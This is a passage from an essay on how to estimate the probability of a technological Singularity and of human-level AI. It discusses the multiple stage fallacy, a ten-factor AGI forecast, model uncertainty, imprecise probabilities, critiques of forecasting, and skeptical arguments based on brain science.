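Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about overconfidence were especially likely to make this last error. To agree with the markets about Trump's last two stages, a forecaster had to assign about 90 percent to one and 80 percent to the other. Those numbers sound rash to anyone who has learned that people are often wrong when they say they are 90 percent sure. Nielsen based his limit of 0.9 partly on that research. The limit is cautious for a single claim, but applying it to every step in a long sequence produces extreme conclusions. For example, a scheduled flight has to get through at least ten steps, from the crew turning up to the brakes working on landing. A passenger who refused to go above 0.9 for any of them would give the flight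 at most a 35 percent chance of arriving.

The Trump forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. In a post-mortem quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver accepted that 2 or 5 percent had been too low, but said that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate". If he was right, his six stages made the estimate five to eight times too low, and a good forecaster would still have expected Trump to lose.

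### The case for multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Kaufman had multiplied a long list of probabilities, each for one thing not going wrong. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier ones, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he had thought it unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a society able to do it would probably have very cheap computers. He had looked for alternative routes to revival and found none with more than a tiny chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

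Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed, and said this was a reason to take such estimates less seriously. His first attempt had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure, and he had cut them down.

Kaufman also pointed out that two bad examples don't prove a method is fallacious. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as the stages of a purchase, by multiplying the rates for each step, and he said this works much better than guessing the overall rate. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that made superforecasters famous, said on Kaufman's Facebook page that the top forecasters used this method all the time. The participant could not remember anyone thinking it inaccurate.

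These are good reasons not to reject the method altogether, but both come from settings where estimates can be checked. A business can measure how many customers drop out at each step, and forecasters in a tournament find out fairly soon whether they were right. Nobody can measure what fraction of human-level machines go on to improve themselves. For the Singularity, listing the steps is useful mainly because it shows where two people disagree. A skeptic and an enthusiast who each write down a number for all three steps may find that they agree about two of them.

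### Splitting events and adding up routes

The probability people give an event can depend on how it is divided. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and a more detailed description usually seems more probable. For example, the probabilities people give to death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to add up to more than the probability they give to death from natural causes as a whole, because the details remind them of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked. In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported that people also seem to start by dividing the probability equally among the possibilities they are shown, and then adjust too little.

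This research mostly concerns alternatives rather than steps that must all succeed, but it suggests how a list of steps could mislead. Each step can succeed or fail, so someone who starts by dividing the probability equally between the two starts at 50 percent, the figure Silver gave all six of his stages. Listing everything that could go wrong also makes failure more vivid, just as naming diseases makes death from natural causes seem more likely.

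The same bias can help enthusiasts, who may list routes to success where skeptics list obstacles. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. If each independently had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. With ten such routes it would be 89 percent. An enthusiast who slightly overestimates every route, and keeps thinking of new ones, can make almost anything look probable. People seldom do this sum explicitly. More often they say there are many ways for something to happen and let the listener conclude that it probably will. The routes are also rarely independent. If computers fail to reach human intelligence because intelligence depends on something nobody understands, improving the brain biologically may fail for the same reason.

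But some alternative routes are real, and leaving them out makes an estimate too low. One of Nielsen's readers argued that machines could transform the world without ever becoming much more intelligent than people, because anyone could copy them as easily as software and run them faster than a brain. If so, C does not require B, and the equation needs another term:

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B) + p(C|not B) × p(not B)

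For Nielsen's most doubtful skeptic, p(B) is 1 percent and the first term is 0.2 percent. If she allows even a 1 percent chance of a transformation without B, the second term is about 1 percent, and her total rises to about 1.2 percent. Nielsen could exclude this route because he defines the Singularity as going through B, but someone who wants to know whether machines will transform the world would be wrong to leave it out.

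Another reader doubted that people's probabilities obey Nielsen's equation. He bet that if you asked someone for the probability of an event, and then for the conditional probabilities of the steps leading to it, the product would not match the first answer. If people make the same kind of mistake at every step, he argued, a longer chain compounds it, so it would be better to ask for the overall probability directly. That would be right if direct guesses were less biased, but people find the Singularity either thrilling or ridiculous, so their direct guesses may be just as bad. A person can at least make both estimates, and if they disagree, she knows that at least one is wrong.

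### Ten factors and 0.4 percent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most thorough use of the method on a question close to Nielsen's. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had done very well in forecasting tournaments. They wrote the paper for a contest that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is much harder to achieve than Nielsen's event A because it includes physical work and limits the cost. It also had to happen within 20 years, rather than the 100 Nielsen allowed.

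Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that had to go right, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had.

| Factor | Probability (percent) | Product so far (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60 | 60 |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40 | 24 |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16 | 3.8 |
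| Engineers invent cheap, good robots and produce them in large numbers | 60 | 2.3 |
| Industry massively expands the production of chips and electricity | 46 | 1.1 |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70 | 0.74 |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90 | 0.67 |
| Wars don't | 70 | 0.47 |
| Pandemics don't | 90 | 0.42 |
| Severe economic depressions don't | 95 | 0.40 |

The cost factor lowers the total the most. It depends largely on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, and other researchers' estimates are far lower. The doubt about learning speed came from self-driving cars, which had taken longer to learn to drive than a teenager does, despite billions of dollars of investment. A machine can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, but it can't practice on real roads that fast. Sanders also could not see how a machine would learn by trial and error to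 teach children to swim.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated criticism of their method. They conceded that any framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and defended theirs against two of the errors that Yudkowsky had described. They said their factors were general enough to cover different kinds of AI, so they had not ignored alternative routes. They also said their probabilities were truly conditional. For instance, they assumed that a world on the way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world, and would face a higher risk of war and restrictive regulation.

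They invited doubters to substitute their own figures, and predicted that it would be hard to get above 10 percent. To reach 10 percent, the ten factors need a geometric mean of about 79 percent, compared with 58 percent in the paper. A mean that high does not seem unreasonable for someone who thinks the factors tend to succeed together.

One of several critics objected that the first three factors (algorithms, cost and chip production) are not separate hurdles, because better algorithms can make up for expensive hardware and cheap hardware can make up for clumsy algorithms. He compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average at 1 in 32, because each quantity has an even chance of being above average. The right answer is 1 in 2, since a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. When the critic added that the number of chips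 needed also depends on how good the algorithms are, Sanders replied that the paper had averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs. This answers part of the objection, but someone who believes in the trade-off would still want a single estimate for all three factors together.

Another critic noticed that half the list consisted of events that could slow progress, with none that could speed it up. He added three: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AGI, and an economic boom that increases investment in the field. Giving each a 5 percent chance of putting AGI back on schedule, he got a total of 14 percent, over 30 times the original figure. Even 1 percent each would bring it to about 3 percent. Sanders called this very reasonable. But the new figure is also fragile, because it comes almost entirely from three numbers the critic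 made up to illustrate his point. He acknowledged that if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right about the first five factors, AGI would miss the deadline by decades in most scenarios, and a race or a boom would then be unlikely to make up the delay.

The same critic questioned the 70 percent for war, which depended heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. That estimate was supposed to assume that the world had already massively expanded chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders agreed that he and his coauthor might have relied too much on the present state of the industry. They had taken explicit care to use conditional probabilities, and one of them is an excellent forecaster, but they may still have estimated the eighth step without fully taking the earlier ones into account.

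Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. He and Allyn-Feuer expected it to help about as much as better software tools already had. Their critics thought that AI able to do research would radically shorten the whole process. That possibility is also a problem for Nielsen's three steps, which put self-improvement (B) after human-level machines (A). If machines below human level can do useful AI research, some of B happens before A and makes A more likely.

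The 0.4 percent figure can be a poor guide to how skeptical Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were. They gave the same demanding kind of AGI a 41 percent probability by 2100, which is well inside Nielsen's range for A, over a slightly shorter period than his. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the deadline.

By late 2026, AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, after many years of development. Suppose that someone therefore raises the first two factors, which concern software, from 60 and 40 percent to 95 percent each. The total rises from 0.4 to only 1.5 percent, because the other eight factors are unchanged. If she raises the cost factor to 95 percent as well, the total reaches about 9 percent.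 To go much higher, she has to become more confident about robots, factories, power stations and political stability. Better software is only indirect evidence about these unless AI can also speed up the engineering, in which case she should revise several of the remaining factors together.

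## When a very high or very low probability is justified

Nielsen found it hard to take seriously anyone who put the chance of human-level machines within a century at 1 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a stricter version of the same event within 20 years at 0.4 percent, and argued for each of the ten factors behind that estimate. Whether an estimate like theirs is overconfident depends on what someone must know to justify it.

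Nielsen's premise was that anyone who gives an event a very high or very low probability has to "understand quite a bit about why" it will or won't happen. Taken literally, this is too strong. Nobody needs a theory of the brain to give a tiny probability to a Singularity next Tuesday, because a single day is such a small part of the time in which it could happen. The premise is more plausible for a deadline a century away, because a tiny probability can no longer be justified by the shortness of the period alone.

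### A million predictions

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, defended a similar premise after readers complained about an online calculator of AI risk. Users chose a probability for dangerous superintelligence within a century, and the lowest option was 0.01 percent. Some readers wanted to enter one in a million or less, and one of them thought even human-level AI was that unlikely.

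Alexander imagined a million predictions of this kind, all about the next hundred years of science and technology. At 25 to a page, they would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and the reader would have to expect only one mistake in all of them.

He also pointed out that a tiny probability for an event implies a tiny probability for every route to it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rat's brain contains all the difficult parts of intelligence, so that the rest is a matter of making it bigger. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that researchers will match a rat this century. Then the chance of human-level AI by this route alone is about 1 percent, which is 10,000 times the reader's estimate of one in a million. To defend that estimate, the reader would need to be almost certain that this route, which he may never have considered, won't work.

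This argument is strong against a probability of one in a million but weak against 1 percent. A hundred predictions fill only four pages, and someone who chose them carefully could probably get no more than one wrong. Nielsen's lower limit of 10 percent for human-level machines therefore needs some other support.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A person who gives an extreme probability usually has an argument for it, and the argument may contain a mistake. People often call this possibility model uncertainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use that term more narrowly, because a bad model is only one of the ways in which an argument can fail. They point out that an expert who calculates the probability of an event X has really calculated its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

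P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Her overall probability should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, she should think it much more likely that the report was mistaken than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

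The next table applies the formula to some invented arguments about the Singularity.

| Probability the argument gives | Chance that it is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 10 percent | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| One in a million | 1 percent | 20 percent | 0.2 percent |
| One in a million | 10 percent | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 30 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 29 percent |
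| 99 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent | 94 percent |
| 99.9999 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent | 95 percent |

The formula lowers very high probabilities, raises very low ones, and barely changes moderate ones. An enthusiast whose argument gives 99 percent ends up at 94 percent, so her chance of being wrong rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. The skeptic in the second row is 99 percent sure that a very strong argument is sound and arrives at 0.2 percent, the same figure as Nielsen's most doubtful skeptic.

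To gauge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if readers checked every journal as closely as they check the best ones. They treat this as a minimum, since many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay produces extra heat. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

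Arguments about machine intelligence rest on much less secure theory than arguments in physics, so the chance that one contains a flaw is probably higher than 10 percent. For example, the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that intelligence may require effects from quantum mechanics or quantum gravity. Nielsen believed that Penrose would admit how speculative this reasoning was.

Disputes about particle colliders show how an argument for a very low probability can fail and how scientists can strengthen it. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists estimated the chance that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent, over a million times the risk they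 had calculated. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an actual gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but observers could only be alive on a planet that had survived. Once the gap was repaired, the estimate fell to less than one in a trillion.

One physicist spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ from the later Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) contrasts this with the physicist Lisa Randall's remark, made about another subject, that we learn nothing from a low risk estimate if its assumptions are far more doubtful than the estimate suggests.

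Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, and all three would have to fail before anyone was in danger. They argued first that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter.

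A skeptic about the Singularity could do the same. If she has three independent arguments, each with a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in 1,000. If she would give the Singularity a 20 percent chance in that case, her total is about 0.02 percent, a tenth of Nielsen's lower limit. (She should probably go higher than 20 percent, though, if three separate arguments had all turned out to be flawed.) But skeptical arguments tend to share premises. If two arguments both assume the brain does something no computer can do, and that assumption is false, then both are flawed.

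Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the probability of the one-in-a-billion catastrophe would rise to about one in ten million.

The method's weak point is that it requires an estimate of the probability of X if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders "we really have very little idea" what this should be. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument against X should return to the probability she would have given X without the argument, since the flaw is not evidence for X. For some claims, that probability is very small.

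### Lottery tickets and teapots

A lottery player can be sure that her ticket has less than a one in a million chance of winning without knowing which number will come up. She can also pass Alexander's test by writing a million sentences of the form "this ticket will not win" and expecting about one mistake. She understands how the lottery works, which fits Nielsen's premise if "understanding" can mean knowing how many outcomes there are and that none is favored.

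The philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined a teapot in space, too small for any telescope to see, to argue that people who assert such things must prove them. One of Nielsen's readers, who thought the Singularity was "tosh", asked whether Nielsen's method would give a respectable probability to "tea-cups in the sky" whenever information was lacking. Nielsen replied that a teacup might well have orbited the Earth, since astronauts take personal belongings with them. He thought a teapot orbiting Saturn was so unlikely that he would rather buy a lottery ticket. It would have had to travel on one of the very few spacecraft sent there, whose designers work to tight weight limits, and the extra mass would have shown up when the craft maneuvered.

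Nielsen knew enough to justify a very low probability. But someone who knew nothing about missions to Saturn could also have rejected the teapot, because countless objects might be orbiting Saturn and there is no reason to single out a teapot. Alexander compares such claims to a dartboard that is red except for one tiny blue spot. Even a poor player can be confident of hitting red. Yudkowsky uses the term "privileging the hypothesis" for the mistake of picking one possibility out of millions, noticing that it is either true or false, and treating the two as comparably likely.

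However, the probability a person gets by counting possibilities depends on how they divide them up, and the method works only when nothing is known that favors one possibility over the others. About 150 million Americans were eligible for the presidency in 2016, but giving Hillary Clinton a one in 150 million chance of winning would have been silly, because polls showed she was a leading candidate.

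A long record can also justify an extreme probability. Alexander considers 5,000 famous theorems, known for an average of 200 years and checked as closely as Pythagoras's. If nobody has disproved any of them in those million theorem-years, the chance that someone will disprove Pythagoras's theorem next year is very small. A person can make this argument without understanding the proof.

All these examples weaken Nielsen's premise. A person can justify an extreme probability without understanding how an event would come about, but she needs to know something that shows the event is very likely or very unlikely, and ignorance of the brain doesn't show either.

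### What kind of claim the Singularity is

The Singularity is like Russell's teapot in that it is one specific story out of a vast number of possible futures. Each detail a forecaster adds makes the story less probable. Even an enthusiast should give a very low probability to the prediction that a particular company will set off an intelligence explosion in March 2031 by a particular method.

But the first event in Nielsen's sequence is much broader. It includes building a human-level machine of any design, in any country, at any time before 2111. Thousands of well-funded researchers are trying to build such machines, whereas nobody is trying to put a teapot into orbit around Saturn. Their efforts don't guarantee success, as the alchemists' failure shows, but they are a reason to think this event more likely than an arbitrary one, as the polls were for Clinton. A skeptic who gives it one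 in a million can't justify that number by calling it one strange idea among many. She needs an argument that the researchers will fail, and the formula limits how low a probability that argument can justify.

Self-improvement and the transformation of the world are harder to classify. Nobody has seen a machine make itself vastly more intelligent, and an intelligence explosion is only one of many ways progress could continue after machines reached human level. A skeptic can fairly say that steady progress, slowing progress and long pauses make up most of the possibilities. An enthusiast can answer that Good's argument gives a reason to expect an explosion in particular. Neither knows the odds nearly as well as a lottery player does.

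The same test applies to a very high probability. An enthusiast who gives the whole sequence 99 percent leaves only 1 percent for all the ways it could fail, including war, economic collapse, strict regulation and an unforeseen obstacle in the research. She could more easily defend 99 percent for the claim that superintelligence is possible in principle, since none of those things would make that claim false.

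### Whether ignorance means 50 percent

When neither side can justify an extreme, people may settle on a probability near the middle. Alexander returned to the subject in 2024 with *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and is not meant to show how much anyone knows. He assigns 50 percent to heads for a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying how, although we know far more about the fair coin.

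Scott Alexander says that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50 percent. He adds that nobody knows this little, since we know, for instance, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new kind of nutcracker. The podcasters Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani dispute his arguments in their episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, including the idea that someone who knows nothing should say 50 percent.

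They have a point, because ignorance doesn't determine how to divide up the possibilities. Someone who divides the probability equally between the Singularity happening by 2111 and not happening by then gives it 50 percent. Someone who instead lists the first half of the period, the second half and "not by 2111" gets 67 percent. Someone who follows Nielsen's sequence has four possible endings (no human-level machines, machines that don't improve themselves, self-improvement without a transformation, and the full Singularity) and gets 25 percent. All three are equally ignorant, so even a number in the middle of the scale, which can seem modest, depends on choices that need defending.

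### Holding a range instead of a number

Nielsen's 0.2 to 73 percent is a range of single estimates that different reasonable people may hold. A person who thinks the evidence is too thin for any single number might want to hold the whole range. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be given a number (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Philosophers and statisticians have since developed theories of imprecise probability, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests imagining the set as a committee in the person's head, with each member holding a definite opinion.

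The best-known argument for using ranges of probability is the economist Daniel Ellsberg's, which uses an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow is included in both options. But the choices look sensible if the person treats the chance of blue as anything from 0 to two-thirds and prefers bets with known odds.

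Unlike a single figure of 50 percent, a range can also show that someone has little evidence. It also avoids the problem of the three equally ignorant people, because one range can include their 25, 50 and 67 percent. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that some versions of the theory do better overall than ordinary probability at keeping beliefs consistent, learning from evidence and ignoring irrelevant differences in how a question is worded.

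A very wide range of probabilities becomes a problem when a person has to act. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage if the Singularity happened. On average, it is worth buying if the probability is above 5 percent. A person whose range is 10 to 60 percent should buy it, and one whose range is 0.1 to 3 percent shouldn't. If her range is 0.1 to 99 percent, she can't tell whether to buy it, and she will have the same problem with almost any decision that depends on the Singularity.

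The philosopher Adam Elga showed how someone who holds a range of probabilities, rather than a single one, might turn down a guaranteed gain. She is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin whose bias she knows nothing about. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the opposite. Together they guarantee her $5. But the value of each bet on its own ranges from a loss of $10 to a gain of $15, so she may refuse both. Elga concluded that beliefs should be precise. Critics answered that some decision rules for ranges do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga conceded this, though those rules give odd advice in other cases.

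A very wide range also makes it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose a person's range for the Singularity is 0.1 to 99.9 percent. She then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the Singularity is coming as if it isn't. Each member of the committee updates correctly, and the range becomes 1 to 99.99 percent. The evidence is strong, but she is almost as undecided as before. If her range had run from 0 to 100 percent, the evidence would not have changed it. The members at 0 and 100 can't move, and the others' updated opinions still cover every figure in between.

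A narrower range works much better, since the same evidence moves a range of 10 to 90 percent to about 53 to 99 percent. But then the person has to explain why she left out everything below 10 percent, which is what Nielsen and his critics disagreed about. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the failure to learn is a general problem for people who include every probability their evidence allows. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which such people either fail to learn or seem to need beliefs that go beyond the evidence.

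One of Nielsen's readers shows how hard it is to stay undecided. He thought an honest range for the probability of the Singularity might run from 0.0001 to 99 percent, or "maybe it will happen, maybe it won't". Two paragraphs later he said he thought the probability was high and the Singularity would happen within 20 years.

### Refusing to give a number

Others reject the question. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by rational methods what people will come to know. The physicist David Deutsch has applied this argument to technology. In an interview with Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, he imagined someone in 1900 trying to predict how people would produce energy. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power, because foreseeing how it worked would have required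 discovering it. Even if someone had told him about nuclear power, he would have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air, because he could not have foreseen the movement that turned people against nuclear power.

Deutsch distinguishes predictions, which follow from good explanations, from prophecies, which don't. He accepts a calculated probability that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but rejects Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century. Deutsch, as quoted by Noah Zender, denies that any good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. The Singularity seems to depend on new knowledge at least as much as any other event does, so if Deutsch is right, Nielsen's skeptic and enthusiast are both prophesying.

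The argument proves that nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, but not that nobody can judge how likely a discovery is. A weak chess player can be almost certain that Garry Kasparov will beat her without knowing any of his moves in advance. A defender of Popper could reply that Kasparov creates little new knowledge in a game, whereas building a mind might take ideas that nobody has imagined. That is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but a person can allow for the need for such ideas by lowering her probability, without knowing what they are.

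Deutsch doesn't seem to avoid forecasts entirely. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists the points of a talk in which Deutsch called artificial general intelligence "inevitable but very hard" and saw no sign that it was imminent. In ordinary language, that is a probability near 1 in the long run and a low one for the near future. When Walker asked about a similar remark on immortality, Deutsch said it would be a mistake as a prediction, but not as a conjecture based on what biology is known to allow. That distinction is of little use to someone deciding what to prepare for, though it may matter in philosophy.

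In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani offers an alternative to probabilities. People should propose courses of action, criticize them as hard as the importance of the decision warrants, and choose the one that best survives. If more than one survives, they should continue the process. This is a reasonable description of how people make many good decisions. But if people are still divided over the Singularity when they have to act, the criticism will be unfinished, and they will want to know which surviving idea is more likely to be right.

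Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, for cases in which nobody knows the odds, and some people say that AI is one of them. Alexander replies that money lost to Knightian uncertainty is as real as any other loss. He describes an investment bank whose model gave a trading strategy a one in 10¹³⁵ chance of failing in a given year. The strategy failed the next year, in the financial crisis of 2007, and saying that the crisis lay outside the model would not have recovered the money. For Alexander, unknown odds are one more reason to avoid extreme probabilities. Ellsberg's urn suggests they may also be a reason to choose differently, for example by paying extra for a plan that works whatever the odds are.

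### Numbers for governments

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They discuss estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which is only one possible result of a Singularity. They do not object to such estimates in principle, and think the estimates may help companies. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of an estimate must be able to justify it to those who doubt it.

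They see three ways to do that, and think all three fail here. Insurers can rely on a record of similar cases, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can rely on theory and on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often a huge asteroid will strike, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". People might trust the judgment of someone with a good forecasting record, but such a record is almost no evidence that the person's very small probabilities are accurate.

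Nobody can use past scores to decide between a skeptic who says one in 1,000 and one who says one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 percent. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. If they forecast the same events, it would still take roughly a hundred thousand on the logarithmic score. No person will ever make that many forecasts about AI.

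The objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The first reader to comment asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a political view that someone who shares all their doubts about the numbers could reject. A government that does nothing is also making a choice, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that unavoidable choices have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities.

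Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of human-level AI to structure scenarios, without relying on exact figures. (Language models did most of the drafting of their RAND report, under human direction.) Defense planners ask whether a war over Taiwan is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether they are prepared, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI, including scenarios in which it advances very quickly, and deciding beforehand which events should prompt a change of plan. Their examples of such events are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI taking over more than half of AI research.

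This advice suits people who disagree about the Singularity, because a skeptic at 2 percent and an enthusiast at 60 can support many of the same preparations. Planners still need probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include and how much to spend on each. Alexander points out that people could call it "very unlikely" that humans will reach Pluto by 2050 and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, although the second would mean overturning known physics. He thinks that people who give a percentage, even a tentative one, at least make clear how unlikely they mean.

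## What follows from not understanding the brain

Many skeptics think that ignorance of the brain does justify a low probability, because people can't build a mind without knowing how one works. In full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To build human-level AI, people need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a copy of a brain, or an equivalent built from scratch.
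2. Nobody is close to having any of these.
3. The necessary knowledge comes slowly.
4. Therefore, human-level AI is far off.

This is a shortened version of the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, which analyzes a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. If the argument works, someone who admits she doesn't understand the brain can still give human-level machines a 1 percent probability, and Nielsen was wrong to rule that figure out.

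### Three skeptics

Allen and Greaves were answering Kurzweil, who dated the Singularity to 2045 on the assumption that technology improves at an accelerating rate. They thought brain science progresses differently. In extracts reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They added that breakthroughs come at irregular intervals and don't arrive when people predict them. They believed nobody could write the software for a Singularity without a deep understanding of cognition, so they expected it to take a very long time.

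AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, objected that Allen and Greaves had described progress only qualitatively. Without some measure of how far brain science has to go and how fast it is moving, nobody can tell whether slow progress will be too slow to get there by a particular date.

The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The Singularity and the Neural Code* (Scientific American, 2016, updated from a 2008 article) that neuroscientists have no idea what the "neural code" is. This code is the set of rules that turn the electrical pulses of neurons into perceptions, memories and intentions. A neuron may send information only through how often it fires. The timing may matter too, in which case the sequences 010101 and 100011 could mean different things although each contains three pulses. Or the information may lie in the pattern across many neurons. The neuroscientist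 Christof Koch told Horgan that so little was known that it was hard to rule out any scheme.

Horgan also described a thought experiment by the neurobiologist Steven Rose, in which a machine records everything in Rose's brain as he watches a red bus coming down the street. Rose argued that nobody could work out his experience from the recording, because his response depends on his whole history, including the time a bus nearly ran him over as a child.

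But Horgan was mainly writing about a different event from Nielsen's. In the Singularity he describes, people merge with computers or upload their minds to them, which may well require decoding a particular person's brain. A machine that isn't made from a person's mind doesn't have to use the brain's code.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Scott Aaronson argued from his experience as a researcher. He compared building human-level AI to P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He didn't spend his life on P versus NP because there were much easier questions that nobody could answer either, and he thought human-level AI was in the same position. He had also worked on AI as a student, and had seen exciting progress in a field that was still very far from its goal. He thought the history of science didn't support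 the idea that a field must either be failing or be about to succeed. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises along the way.

### The size of the genome

Kurzweil's best-known reply to arguments of this kind is that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because it fits into the genome. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which hold 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so Kurzweil calculated in 2010 that it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes. He attributed about half of that to the brain, and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of computer code.

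The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called Kurzweil's starting point, that the genome is a blueprint of the brain, "utterly false". The genome holds a set of molecular tools, with instructions that make each cell respond to its surroundings, and the brain takes shape through the interactions of billions of cells. Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's accounting. Nobody could work out its function from those bytes, so biologists had to discover by experiment that it interacts with other proteins to control how cells multiply.

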